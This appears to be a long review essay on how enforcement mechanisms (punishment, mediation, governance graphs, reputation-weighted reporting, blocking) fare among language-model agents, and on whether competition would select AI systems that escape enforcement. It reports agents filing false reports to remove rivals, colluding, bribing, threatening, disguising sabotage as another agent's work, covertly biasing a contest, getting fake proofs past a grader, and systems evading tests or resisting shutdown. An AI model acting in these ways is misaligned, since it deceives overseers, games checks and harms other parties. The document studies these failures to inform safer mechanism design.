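The option to punish explains only part of this. GPT-4o-mini often avoided the sanctioning group and still contributed 74%, while o3-mini at medium reasoning always joined it and contributed little more than half. The traditional models also gave out at least twice as many rewards as punishments, whereas people in the experiment the study copied punished more than they rewarded. But no agent running on a traditional model contributed five tokens or fewer, so there was hardly anyone to punish. The results don't show what these agents would have done if a free rider had joined them.

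### Newer models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models more recent than those Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used in early 2025. In games with no enforcement, all six defected when they played only once, with or without reasoning. Agents cooperated most when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each did, or let a mediator choose for them according to a publicly known plan. Playing repeatedly helped much less if partners kept changing.

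Newer studies have conflicting findings on whether letting agents punish one another increases cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a four-player game modelled on Fehr and Gächter's, using models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Punishment had little room to help, though, because most of the models were already contributing more than three-quarters of their points by the last round of games without it.

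*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also reports no gain from punishment at any model size tested. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, as contributors did in some of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), by contrast, agents punished in every run, and final contributions were always higher than in games without punishment.

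*Avalon-M1* (2026) tested a model at several points during training that rewarded agents for their collective results. With punishment, the model's contributions to a public good stayed close to the maximum throughout training, but without it they peaked midway, collapsed, and partly recovered. Training for collective results therefore did not remove the need for enforcement.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers word the instructions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, and one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. If reordering the actions can matter this much, the effect of punishment on one model under one set of instructions is weak evidence about AI agents in general.

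An agent with the power to punish others may favor those who bribe it, or set fines badly. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which one of five agents was a leader who could fine the rest. Even when told to put the group's earnings first, leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered them bribes. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered bribes, but their leaders set fines so badly that punishment reduced the gains from cooperating.

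Baltaji and Varshney also tried publishing every contribution, bribe and fine, with mixed results. When one member always free rode and offered the leader a small bribe, publishing this information lowered the group's earnings. The other members may have contributed less once they could see that free riding went unpunished.

### A market with cheats in it

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several kinds of enforcement in a market where eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 traded for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each of the other goods therefore had a net gain of 4 points. But an agent could also accept a trade, take the goods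 and deliver nothing.

The researchers told the agents to care only about their own points. As the market went on, the researchers also added traders programmed to cheat, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average points an honest agent earned under four kinds of enforcement and with none.

| Enforcement | How it worked | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
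|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides agreed, a mediator made the swap and neither could cheat | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Top-down governance | An automatic regulator issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents could only talk and warn one another | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Court | A victim paid 1 point to complain; a guilty agent paid 5 and the victim received 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
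| Costly sanctions | Any agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Agents with a court or costly sanctions did worse than agents with no enforcement, even before the cheats arrived. Ng and Shen say sanctions failed because of second-order free riding, and the court failed because of filing fees and the risk of a penalty. This could explain why neither helped, but not why both did harm. Agents that never punished anyone or filed a complaint should have earned about as much as agents with no enforcement. Perhaps some agents wasted points on punishing others, or traded less to avoid being punished.

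Contracts had worked well in the simpler games of Tewolde and colleagues, but here they also did worse than no enforcement. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they completed only about a fifth as many trades.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. In a second experiment, they tested mediation against agents instructed to sabotage the market. Honest agents earned 13% less than before under one version of the instructions and 14% more under another. Ng and Shen suggest that the second group of saboteurs gave honest agents more chances to trade, but an increase of that size could also mean that results vary a lot from run to run. Mediation's 15% lead over the next best mechanism, which let agents cut ties with cheats, is therefore uncertain. Its lead over costly sanctions is much harder to attribute to chance, because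 honest agents earned more than twice as much under mediation.

### Fining sellers that collude

A mediator can make a swap safe because it controls both halves of the exchange. Collusion is harder for a mediator to stop, because two sellers can keep prices high by each concentrating on a different product, without doing anything that looks wrong on a particular day.

Pierucci and colleagues propose governing such agents with a governance graph, a public set of rules that a computer can apply. It specifies who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions bring a penalty and how to record the evidence. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a version in a companion paper. Their graph gives each seller a status, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and defines every permitted change of status, including how a seller can return to good standing. One program looks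 for evidence of collusion in public market data, and another applies only the penalties that the graph allows.

In the test, two agents repeatedly chose how much to produce of each of two products, whose prices fell as output rose. The researchers measured collusion by how far the agents divided the products between them, compared with what competing firms would do. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each condition.

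| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Governance graph with enforced penalties | 5.6% |

The small difference in collusion between a written ban and no rules could be due to chance. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more on average with the ban than without it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues aimed to make the expected penalty at least as large as the gain from colluding. This is the deterrence condition given earlier, for the case with no false sanctions. Fines started at 35% of a seller's profit for the round, then rose to 75% and finally to all of it. Sellers still received 427 fines over the 90 runs, nearly five a run, so the threat alone did not stop them from breaking the rules.

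A more serious weakness of the test is that the program that looked for collusion used the same measures of market division that the researchers used to judge success. If sellers had found another way to keep prices high, both the program and the researchers might have missed it. Sellers' profits were 16% lower than with no rules, but the fines caused some of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

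### Crime in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared blocking with punishment in four studies totaling 79 runs. They tested CoordX, a system that two of the three researchers had designed, and all three had designed the rules it uses to check actions. To limit bias from this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses and methods before each study's first main run and reported every run.

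Ten agents lived in a simulated town where they could work, talk, vote and commit four kinds of crime: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. All ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because a town of Grok agents had been extremely violent in an earlier simulation. One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to create conflict. It committed most of the crimes, so the results on deterrence mainly reflect its behavior.

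CoordX keeps a shared record of every action, with a digital signature showing who took it, and can block an action before it takes effect. In the first two studies, a rule that blocked the four crimes stopped 124 attempts, and crime stayed at zero in all eight runs. Signing actions without blocking or punishing any of them made no clear difference.

The second study also tested sanctions, and towns with them had more crime than towns without them. But agents could report a crime only at the police station, and they rarely did. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere. Some towns relied on witnesses to prove a report, and others used the shared record.

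| Third study, five runs of each kind | Witnesses | Shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Share of crimes sanctioned | 14% | 31% |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |

The gap between 42% and 92% follows largely from the design. The researchers based the chance of proof by witnesses on police figures for New South Wales, while the shared record proved every report of a real crime. The agents' behavior is more informative. In four of five pairs of runs, towns with the shared record had less crime. But agents in those towns also knew from their instructions that a reported crime would always be proven, so the difference could have come from the proof itself or from the agents expecting it.

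Sanctions did not change Anchor's behaviour. It received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that agents follow their profiles more than they respond to consequences. In its written reasoning, Anchor did treat being reported as more conflict rather than as a loss.

But crime was also still profitable. Intimidation, the most common crime, gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a sanction for it took away 210. Intimidation was therefore unprofitable only if more than 38% of crimes led to a sanction. About 23% of Anchor's crimes did, so even an agent that cared only about influence would have had reason to continue. At that rate, a sanction would have had to take away more than about 345 points to make intimidation unprofitable. The study shows that these sanctions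 failed to deter Anchor, but it doesn't show that heavier ones would have failed too.

### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program ran the town. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations. In half of its 20 runs, Anchor's organisation hosted the platform and so blocked crimes, kept the only record and judged reports.

There were no crimes when the host was honest, but when it cheated, it let its own side commit 71 crimes and erased them from the record. It upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints, though it did uphold false reports against its rivals. In the other ten runs, each organisation checked the record for itself, and an action took effect only if the other two approved it. There were no crimes in these runs, despite the same attempts to cheat.

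This shows that the system worked as intended. The researchers scripted the cheating and expected these results from the design. They did not test what would happen if an organisation refused to approve its rivals' legitimate actions.

The design did not determine how the victims reacted. The researchers expected agents in the other two organisations to stop complaining once their complaints achieved nothing, or to retaliate. But their complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, and they tried to retaliate no more often than under an honest host. Nobody proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation. The victims may have needed more than two days to organise.

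### Blocking or punishing

Blocking has a clear advantage when it is possible, because a blocked action fails whatever the agent wants. Deterrence works only if someone reports and proves the violation and the agent responds to the penalty. Reporting can also be dangerous. In the third study, agents committed 32 crimes against others who had reported a crime. The market results also favour prevention, since mediation stopped cheating before it happened.

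However, a blocked agent may lose little by trying again, unlike a honeybee worker whose eggs are destroyed. Anchor lost only part of a turn when CoordX refused an action, and it made 109 of the 124 blocked attempts in the first two studies. Blocking did not make Anchor less inclined to commit crimes, so the town stayed safe only while the block worked.

A block also has to cover every harmful action. Some towns in the first study allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching.

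Blocking is limited mainly by the need to define violations in advance. CoordX can check which action an agent is taking and how often it has done so before, but not whether a permitted message is misleading. Collusion can be just as hard to define, because each production decision may be legitimate and only the pattern over many rounds suggests a problem. Penalties after the fact may then be the best option, even though they bring back the errors of imperfect monitoring. Hyland-Wood and colleagues recommend blocking actions that must never happen and using the shared record to punish other violations.

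Rules that block more actions can also hinder honest work. CoordX removed only 4 of the town's 39 tools, all 4 of which were crimes, and the researchers did not measure how much this hindered honest agents. They cite a test of CaMeL, which restricts what a single agent can do. The agent completed 77% of its tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence.

### Who supplies the goals?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that experiments like these reveal little about what AI agents would do elsewhere, because the experimenter sets both the rules and the stakes. For example, Ng and Shen told their agents to maximise their own points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not, but they explained the payoffs and told the agents they were in a public goods game. A model's training data probably contains many descriptions of that game, so the model may repeat a familiar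 result without working out what to do.

Bin Tareaf tested for this kind of repetition with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally both get nothing after a refusal. In Bin Tareaf's version, a player who refused got 40 points, so an agent should refuse any offer below 40. Only one of 12 models did this consistently. Another refused only offers of 30 or less, close to the point at which people refuse in the ordinary game, although it would have gained more points by also refusing offers of 33 and 37.

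Anagnou and Salge accept that experiments with people also set the payoffs, but they think those experiments differ because researchers already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory. A company might tell its AI purchasing agent to get a good deal, while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier. It is hard to predict whether the instruction or the training would influence the agent more, or what penalty would change its behaviour.

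The objection seems right about deterrence, since a penalty deters an agent only if it affects something the agent acts to protect. It matters less for blocking. The assigned goals are also sometimes realistic, because owners will often tell agents to make money. And instructions don't fully determine what agents do. Baltaji and Varshney found that leaders told to put the group first still went easy on free riders who offered bribes.

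Anagnou and Salge also warn that a sanctioned agent may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before. Researchers therefore need to measure what agents do after a sanction, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues did by recording when each offender next committed a crime.

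## What happens when AI agents turn the enforcement system against their rivals?

Enforcers who rely on reports depend on the agents that file them, and an agent may want to report a rival that has done nothing wrong. Suppose enforcers uphold a false report with probability s, the rival's removal is worth G to the reporter, and the reporter loses L if they reject the report. A false report then pays if

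sG > (1 − s)L

If enforcers remove every agent that anyone reports, a false report always succeeds (s = 1), so an agent benefits from filing one whenever it would be better off without its rival. Checking reports first lowers s. But if a rejected report carries no penalty (L = 0), a false report is still worth trying.

### Three competitions

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested what language models do with this opportunity in three simulated competitions. In the first, each agent advertised a product on a social network, and 64 simulated users each voted for the post they liked best. In the second, randomly paired chatbots answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, each agent could take up to 100 fish per round from a lake that could hold 3,000. The stock regrew by at most 225 fish a round, so three agents taking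 the maximum were enough to shrink it.

The researchers adapted the rules from real ones: Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Half of the agents in each run were set up to misbehave, in one of four ways:

- Extra training on a narrow set of examples, which contained bad advice and insecure computer code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave much more widely.
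- A prompt to win at all costs, which did not mention enforcement.
- A prompt that also hinted at using the enforcement system to remove competitors.
- A prompt that told the agent outright to file reports for this purpose.

The researchers ran each setting eight times with different random seeds, and each run lasted up to 15 rounds. Any agent could report any other and give a reason. The researchers told every agent that it was responsible for reporting violations and that a reported agent might be banned. Under the simplest mechanism, called Naive, a single report removed an agent for the rest of the run.

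### False reports that nobody asked for

The extra training contained nothing about reports, but most of the reports filed by agents that received it were false in the advertising and chatbot competitions. Some agents wrote down their reasons, and one planned to report another agent because their products competed directly. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the training on a different model. More training examples also led to more false reports.

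The researchers scored each mechanism on how well it targeted violators. The score is 1 if violators and compliant agents disappear at the same rate, as they would if removals were random, and 2 if violators steadily disappear twice as fast. With these agents, Naive scored 1.33 in advertising and 1.10 among the chatbots. The false-sanction rate was almost as high as the sanction rate, so complying did little to protect an agent.

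In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, and Naive scored 3.14. The reports were probably accurate in part because every agent could see how much the others had caught, so violations were easy to spot. The agents that caught the most were also the rivals most worth removing, so even a selfish report was likely to be true. In advertising, the rival most worth removing is the one with the most popular post, and that post may not have broken any rule.

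This protection depended on how the agents came to misbehave. With prompted agents, Naive scored below 1 in the fishery, meaning it removed compliant agents faster than violators. Indiscriminate false reports could end the fishery within three rounds by removing most of the agents.

The agents may not have calculated how much they would gain by removing a rival. With 64 voters, removing one of 16 advertisers gives each of the others about 0.27 extra votes a round on average, while removing one of 64 gives each less than 0.02. Yet agents filed false reports at about the same rate regardless of group size. That fits the condition above, because a report that has no downside is worth filing for even a small gain, but it also fits agents that don't calculate at all.

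The chatbots' instructions may have encouraged some of the abuse. After early trials produced few reports, the researchers told the chatbots to think about their place on the leaderboard and about whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Mentioning the two together could have suggested reporting opponents as a way to climb the leaderboard. But all the chatbots received this instruction, so it can't explain why the misbehaving ones filed more false reports than the rest.

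Some agents also sent private messages to intimidate competitors or to ask others to report a third agent, and some in the fishery threatened to report a competitor to gain leverage over it. An agent that gives in to such a threat changes its behaviour without anyone filing a report, so the enforcers would have no record of it.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared Naive with four mechanisms that check reports before acting on them. The verifier is a small language model that reads the rules, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's actions in the last three rounds. It cannot see the accused agent's private reasoning.

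| Mechanism | What triggers a removal | What a rejected report costs the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Any report | Nothing, because it rejects none |
| Checked | A report that the verifier upholds | Nothing |
| Backfire | A report that the verifier upholds | Removal |
| RepVote | Enough reports, weighted by reputation, and the verifier's agreement | Some reputation |
| EscRepVote | The same as RepVote | More reputation with each rejected report |

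In the last two mechanisms, a reporter's reputation is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its past reports. If the verifier has upheld v of them and rejected f, its reputation under RepVote is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. The verifier checks the accused agent once that score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. The score then returns to zero, and the reputations of all the reporters change according to the result.

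EscRepVote makes each rejected report count for more than the one before:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k is a penalty factor, normally 3. Take an agent with four upheld reports and four rejected ones. Under RepVote its reputation is 6/11, or 0.55, so two such agents can trigger a check together. Under EscRepVote it is 6/37, or 0.16, and it would take five of them.

The escalation is meant to stop agents from offsetting false reports with true ones. Suppose an agent files 300 reports and wants to keep a reputation of at least 2/3, so that it can always trigger a check alone. Under RepVote, 100 reports can be false. If every rejected report counted three times as much, without escalation, 42 could be false. Under EscRepVote, only 9 can be false.

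Honest reporters can lose their reputations too. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, if a constant share of an agent's reports is rejected, however small, its reputation eventually falls to zero. The formula doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake or an error by the verifier. If the verifier rejected a tenth of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation would be back at 2/3 after 20 reports, about 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. This matters little in a run of 15 rounds. A platform that operated for years would probably have to stop counting old rejections, which would also let dishonest reporters recover their reputations.

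### No mechanism won everywhere

The three competitions and four kinds of misbehaving agent make 12 settings. The table shows the scores, where 1 is no better than random removal.

| Setting | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, narrow training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
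| Advertising, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, narrow training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
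| Fishery, narrow training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire had the worst single score, 0.72, but it also came first most often, with five wins to EscRepVote's four, and its average score was slightly higher. All five of its wins were against agents whose prompts hinted at or called for abusing reports.

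Some of these differences are probably chance. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four seeds to test different penalty factors, it scored 3.40 at the usual factor of 3 in advertising with narrowly trained agents, compared with 2.76 in the main experiment. Rankings that depend on gaps of a few tenths are therefore unreliable. The gap between Backfire's 6.83 and EscRepVote's 1.83 among chatbots told to abuse reports is much less likely to be chance.

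### Catching violators without removing the innocent

Backfire does well against agents that file many false reports because most of them soon have one rejected and are removed. It does badly when violators rarely file false reports, since those agents stay while honest reporters go on making mistakes. If a compliant agent files one honest report a round and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of such reports, Backfire has a 79% chance of removing that agent within 15 rounds. Compliant agents would be safer if they never reported anyone, but then the system would catch few violators.

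EscRepVote punishes a false report only by reducing the reporting agent's influence, so a violator stays until other agents report it. EscRepVote is therefore slower to remove violators in some settings, but it also removes fewer compliant agents. When advertisers were told to win at all costs, EscRepVote and Backfire removed similar shares of violators by the end, but Backfire removed about twice as large a share of compliant agents.

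Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect. That seems sensible, but the score doesn't show what share of violators or compliant agents a mechanism removes. A mechanism that steadily removed 4% of violators and 1% of compliant agents would score 4, while one that removed 90% and 45% would score 2. The second would be better if a single remaining violator could do great harm, and the first if wrongful removals were the greater worry.

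### A fallible judge

An agent that convinces the verifier with a false report gets its rival removed and raises its own reputation. EscRepVote would then give more influence to the agents that are best at deceiving the verifier. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target the verifier directly, but their experiments don't test this.

The verifier was a very small model, because checking every report with a large one would be expensive. A more capable model might be harder to fool. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which an agent had to make decisions from the reports of four scouts, without being told that one of them lied at a fixed rate. When the scout lied most, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while two Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The scouts' reports overlapped, however, so the agent could catch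 the liar by comparing them, and a verifier that reads a single accusation often has nothing to compare it with.

The final scores also depend on a language model. GPT-5-mini decided afterwards which agents had broken a rule, and it missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a stronger model identified, so some of the agents counted as wrongly removed had probably broken a rule.

Organisations can settle some accusations by checking a shared record, without a judge. In the divided town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied, the cheating host upheld all 55 false reports that its own side filed, penalising an innocent agent each time. When the other organisations checked the record themselves, they upheld none of the same reports. But checking such a record would not have settled whether an advertisement was deceptive.

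### New names and false complaints

Reputation also works only if agents keep the same identity. In these experiments they had to, but on an open platform an agent with a reputation of 0.16 could return under a new name and start again at 2/3. It could also run several accounts and use them all to report the same rival. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, 2026) argues that language-model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need.

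Fake accounts may already be common. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public system that records reviews of AI agents on several blockchains. The researchers used shared sources of funding to flag 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable fake identities. Many agents had no rating left once the flagged reviews were removed. Agents seemed to be building up reputations rather than attacking rivals, but the same accounts could also be used for attacks.

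Customer complaints are open to similar abuse. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI sellers that invented product features, on a platform that had access to complaints but not the truth about the products. Its mechanism ignores complaints up to slightly above the level honest sellers receive by mistake, about 7.5% of sales in the simulation, and lowers a seller's reputation for any beyond that. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this mechanism, compared with 96% under an older rule that calculates reputation much as RepVote does.

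A dishonest seller can exploit this allowance. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and 90% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead about 3% of its buyers and still keep its complaint rate within the 7.5% limit. If only 30% of misled buyers complain, it can mislead 10%. Rivals can also use up an honest seller's allowance. With 1,000 sales, an honest seller would expect about 50 mistaken complaints, so another 26 from accounts controlled by a competitor would put it over the limit. Yang and colleagues leave collusion among sellers to future work.

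### Attacks without a report

An agent can also get a rival punished by planting evidence. Anthropic ran a test in which three agents shared a server, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Agents soon started sabotaging one another, and some deployed harmful code disguised as another agent's work. A verifier that judged agents by their visible actions could blame the wrong one. Some agents also acted as enforcers themselves by revoking the others' access to the server.

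Agents can also bias the rules. In several runs, agents running on Mythos 5 proposed to settle the dispute with a performance contest. The agent working in Rust suggested measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that purpose. The others accepted the result and gave up the work their users had assigned. This was arguably an improvement, since it ended the conflict without sabotage. But no system for checking reports would have found anything wrong, because no agent broke a rule.

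*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers a similar case in catalogues of software tools that agents choose from. A publisher can use its own catalogue entry to make claims about a competitor, and an agent may read them before choosing a tool. The publisher is who it says it is and the entry gives the agent no instructions, so an auditor would see only one company's description of another.

### Honest reports that nobody acts on

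An enforcement system can also fail in the opposite way, when reporting has no effect. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One discovered how to get fake proofs past the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Fourteen agents used the trick, but 24 refused and tried to stop it by warning the others, filing bug reports or demanding that the cheats lose credit. Nobody read the reports as they came in, and the agents could neither dispute a proof nor penalize the agent that submitted it.

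Agents don't always make the effort to police each other. *Form Without Function* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that its agents hardly ever downvoted posts. It found no evidence that they enforced community norms. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the instructions made every agent responsible for reporting, so agents may have filed more reports, both true and false, than they would on an ordinary platform.

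If the 24 objectors had been able to remove other agents, they might have stopped the cheating, but under a mechanism like Naive the 14 cheats could have removed them first. Letting agents request a second check of disputed proofs would have been safer, because a genuine proof would pass that check even if a cheat had falsely challenged it.

Ye and Steinhardt's experiments can't show which kind of agent would prevail over a longer period. Each agent was either good or bad from the start, whereas a real one might report honestly for months and lie only when a lot was at stake. Nobody replaced the agents that were removed, and the survivors didn't copy more successful rivals. An agent skilled at abusing reports could therefore outlast its competitors in one run but could not become more common in the next.

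## Would competition among AI systems favour those that escape enforcement?

People who run AI agents tend to keep and copy the ones that do well and replace the rest. An agent that does better by escaping enforcement could spread this way, as evasive tumour cells do. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will probably favour selfish AI systems.

### Hendrycks's argument

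Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later individuals resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others, as the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. Here too, a system counts as selfish because of its effects, whatever its motives.

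Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to do better because they have more options. Suppose one company's agent never breaks the law, while another's breaks it whenever the expected fine is smaller than the profit. Each of 100 tasks offers an illegal shortcut worth 12 tokens, and the fine for being caught is 40. Inspectors catch half of the violations in 90 of the tasks but only a tenth in the other 10. An agent that always took the shortcut would lose 640 tokens overall, so the fines would eliminate indiscriminate cheats. An agent that took it only in the 10 poorly inspected tasks would gain 80, which would give it an advantage over the law-abiding agent, which would gain nothing.

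Competition could also weaken the enforcers. A company that checks every decision its agent makes is slower than one that doesn't, and after months without an error the checks look like a waste of money. Hendrycks thinks the strength of these pressures will depend on how fast AI systems change, how many variants there are and how hard companies and countries compete.

### A coalition against defectors

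One of Hendrycks's proposed defences is an AI Leviathan, a coalition of agents that restrains defectors. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The idea comes from human societies, where people band together against would-be tyrants, partly because weapons let weak people defeat strong ones. Similarly, many AI agents with different goals, along with people who agree to take part, could stop any one agent from seizing too much power.

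Hendrycks acknowledges that the coalition would fail if one agent were stronger than all the others combined. It could also fail against a weaker agent if some members left the work to others. Suppose one agent controls 40% of the computing power and 60 others control 1% each. All 60 together have more than the one agent, but if 20 don't contribute, the remaining 40 only match it.

The members could also collude against people. To prevent this, Hendrycks suggests making AI systems depend on humans, for example by designing them to work properly only if people are doing well. But systems that could manage without people would probably be more efficient, so competition would favour any that found a way around the requirement.

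A coalition also needs to know which agents to restrain. Agents that hide their defection would keep the gains, and members could falsely accuse their rivals, as agents did in the simulated competitions.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this will make them selfish. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit much of their temperament, and differ in how many puppies they have. But breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and in many breeds they have chosen gentle, obedient animals.

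Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems have so far been domesticated in this sense, because developers decide which ones to copy, change or withdraw. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since some breeders want aggressive dogs and an army could select the most lethal AI weapons.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply, arguing that developers under pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices have much the same effect as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines competed for passengers who wanted safe flights, regulators set standards, and flying became much safer. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

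Domestication works best when people can observe a trait and select on it directly, such as whether a puppy has floppy ears or an aeroplane crashes. If they can select only on a sign of the trait, such as a test score or a customer's rating, they favour anything that produces the sign, including faking it. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. The tests were meant to favour cleaner cars, but they also favoured cars with software that detected when a test was under way.

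Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that works out how developers select systems and hides its selfishness from them. They reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the argument that selection would produce selfish AI may be circular. They also see no compelling reason to expect systems to become slightly more selfish in each generation without developers noticing and selecting against it.

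This objection to the claim that selection would create selfish motives is fair, but evasion doesn't require a motive. The digital organisms that paused their replication during a test had no intentions, and the experimenter was selecting against fast replication. They still copied themselves between tests, so they were only partly domesticated.

Another objection to the comparison with breeding is that developers don't fully understand how their systems work. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But breeders also got unexpected results, such as potato plants that turned poisonous.

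Boudry and Friederich discuss AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that, over many generations, such systems could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. The two philosophers can't rule out that someone will release AI systems into this state by accident, or set up a contest for survival on purpose.

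In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment. They think researchers have underestimated the risk that AI systems will evolve. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry replies that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Commercial agents may fall between the two scenarios, because companies decide which agents to run, but customers and rivals largely determine which ones make money.

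### A market that selects prompts

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such a market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each run, 20 agents answered arithmetic questions such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936) for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave.

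Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they instead paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers took the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, had a language model rewrite it, and gave it to a new agent. For comparison, they ran a version with no payments, in which they replaced two agents at random each round.

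The table shows averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because they had no memory and the researchers never told them the payment rule or how they were doing. Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. One prompt there began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

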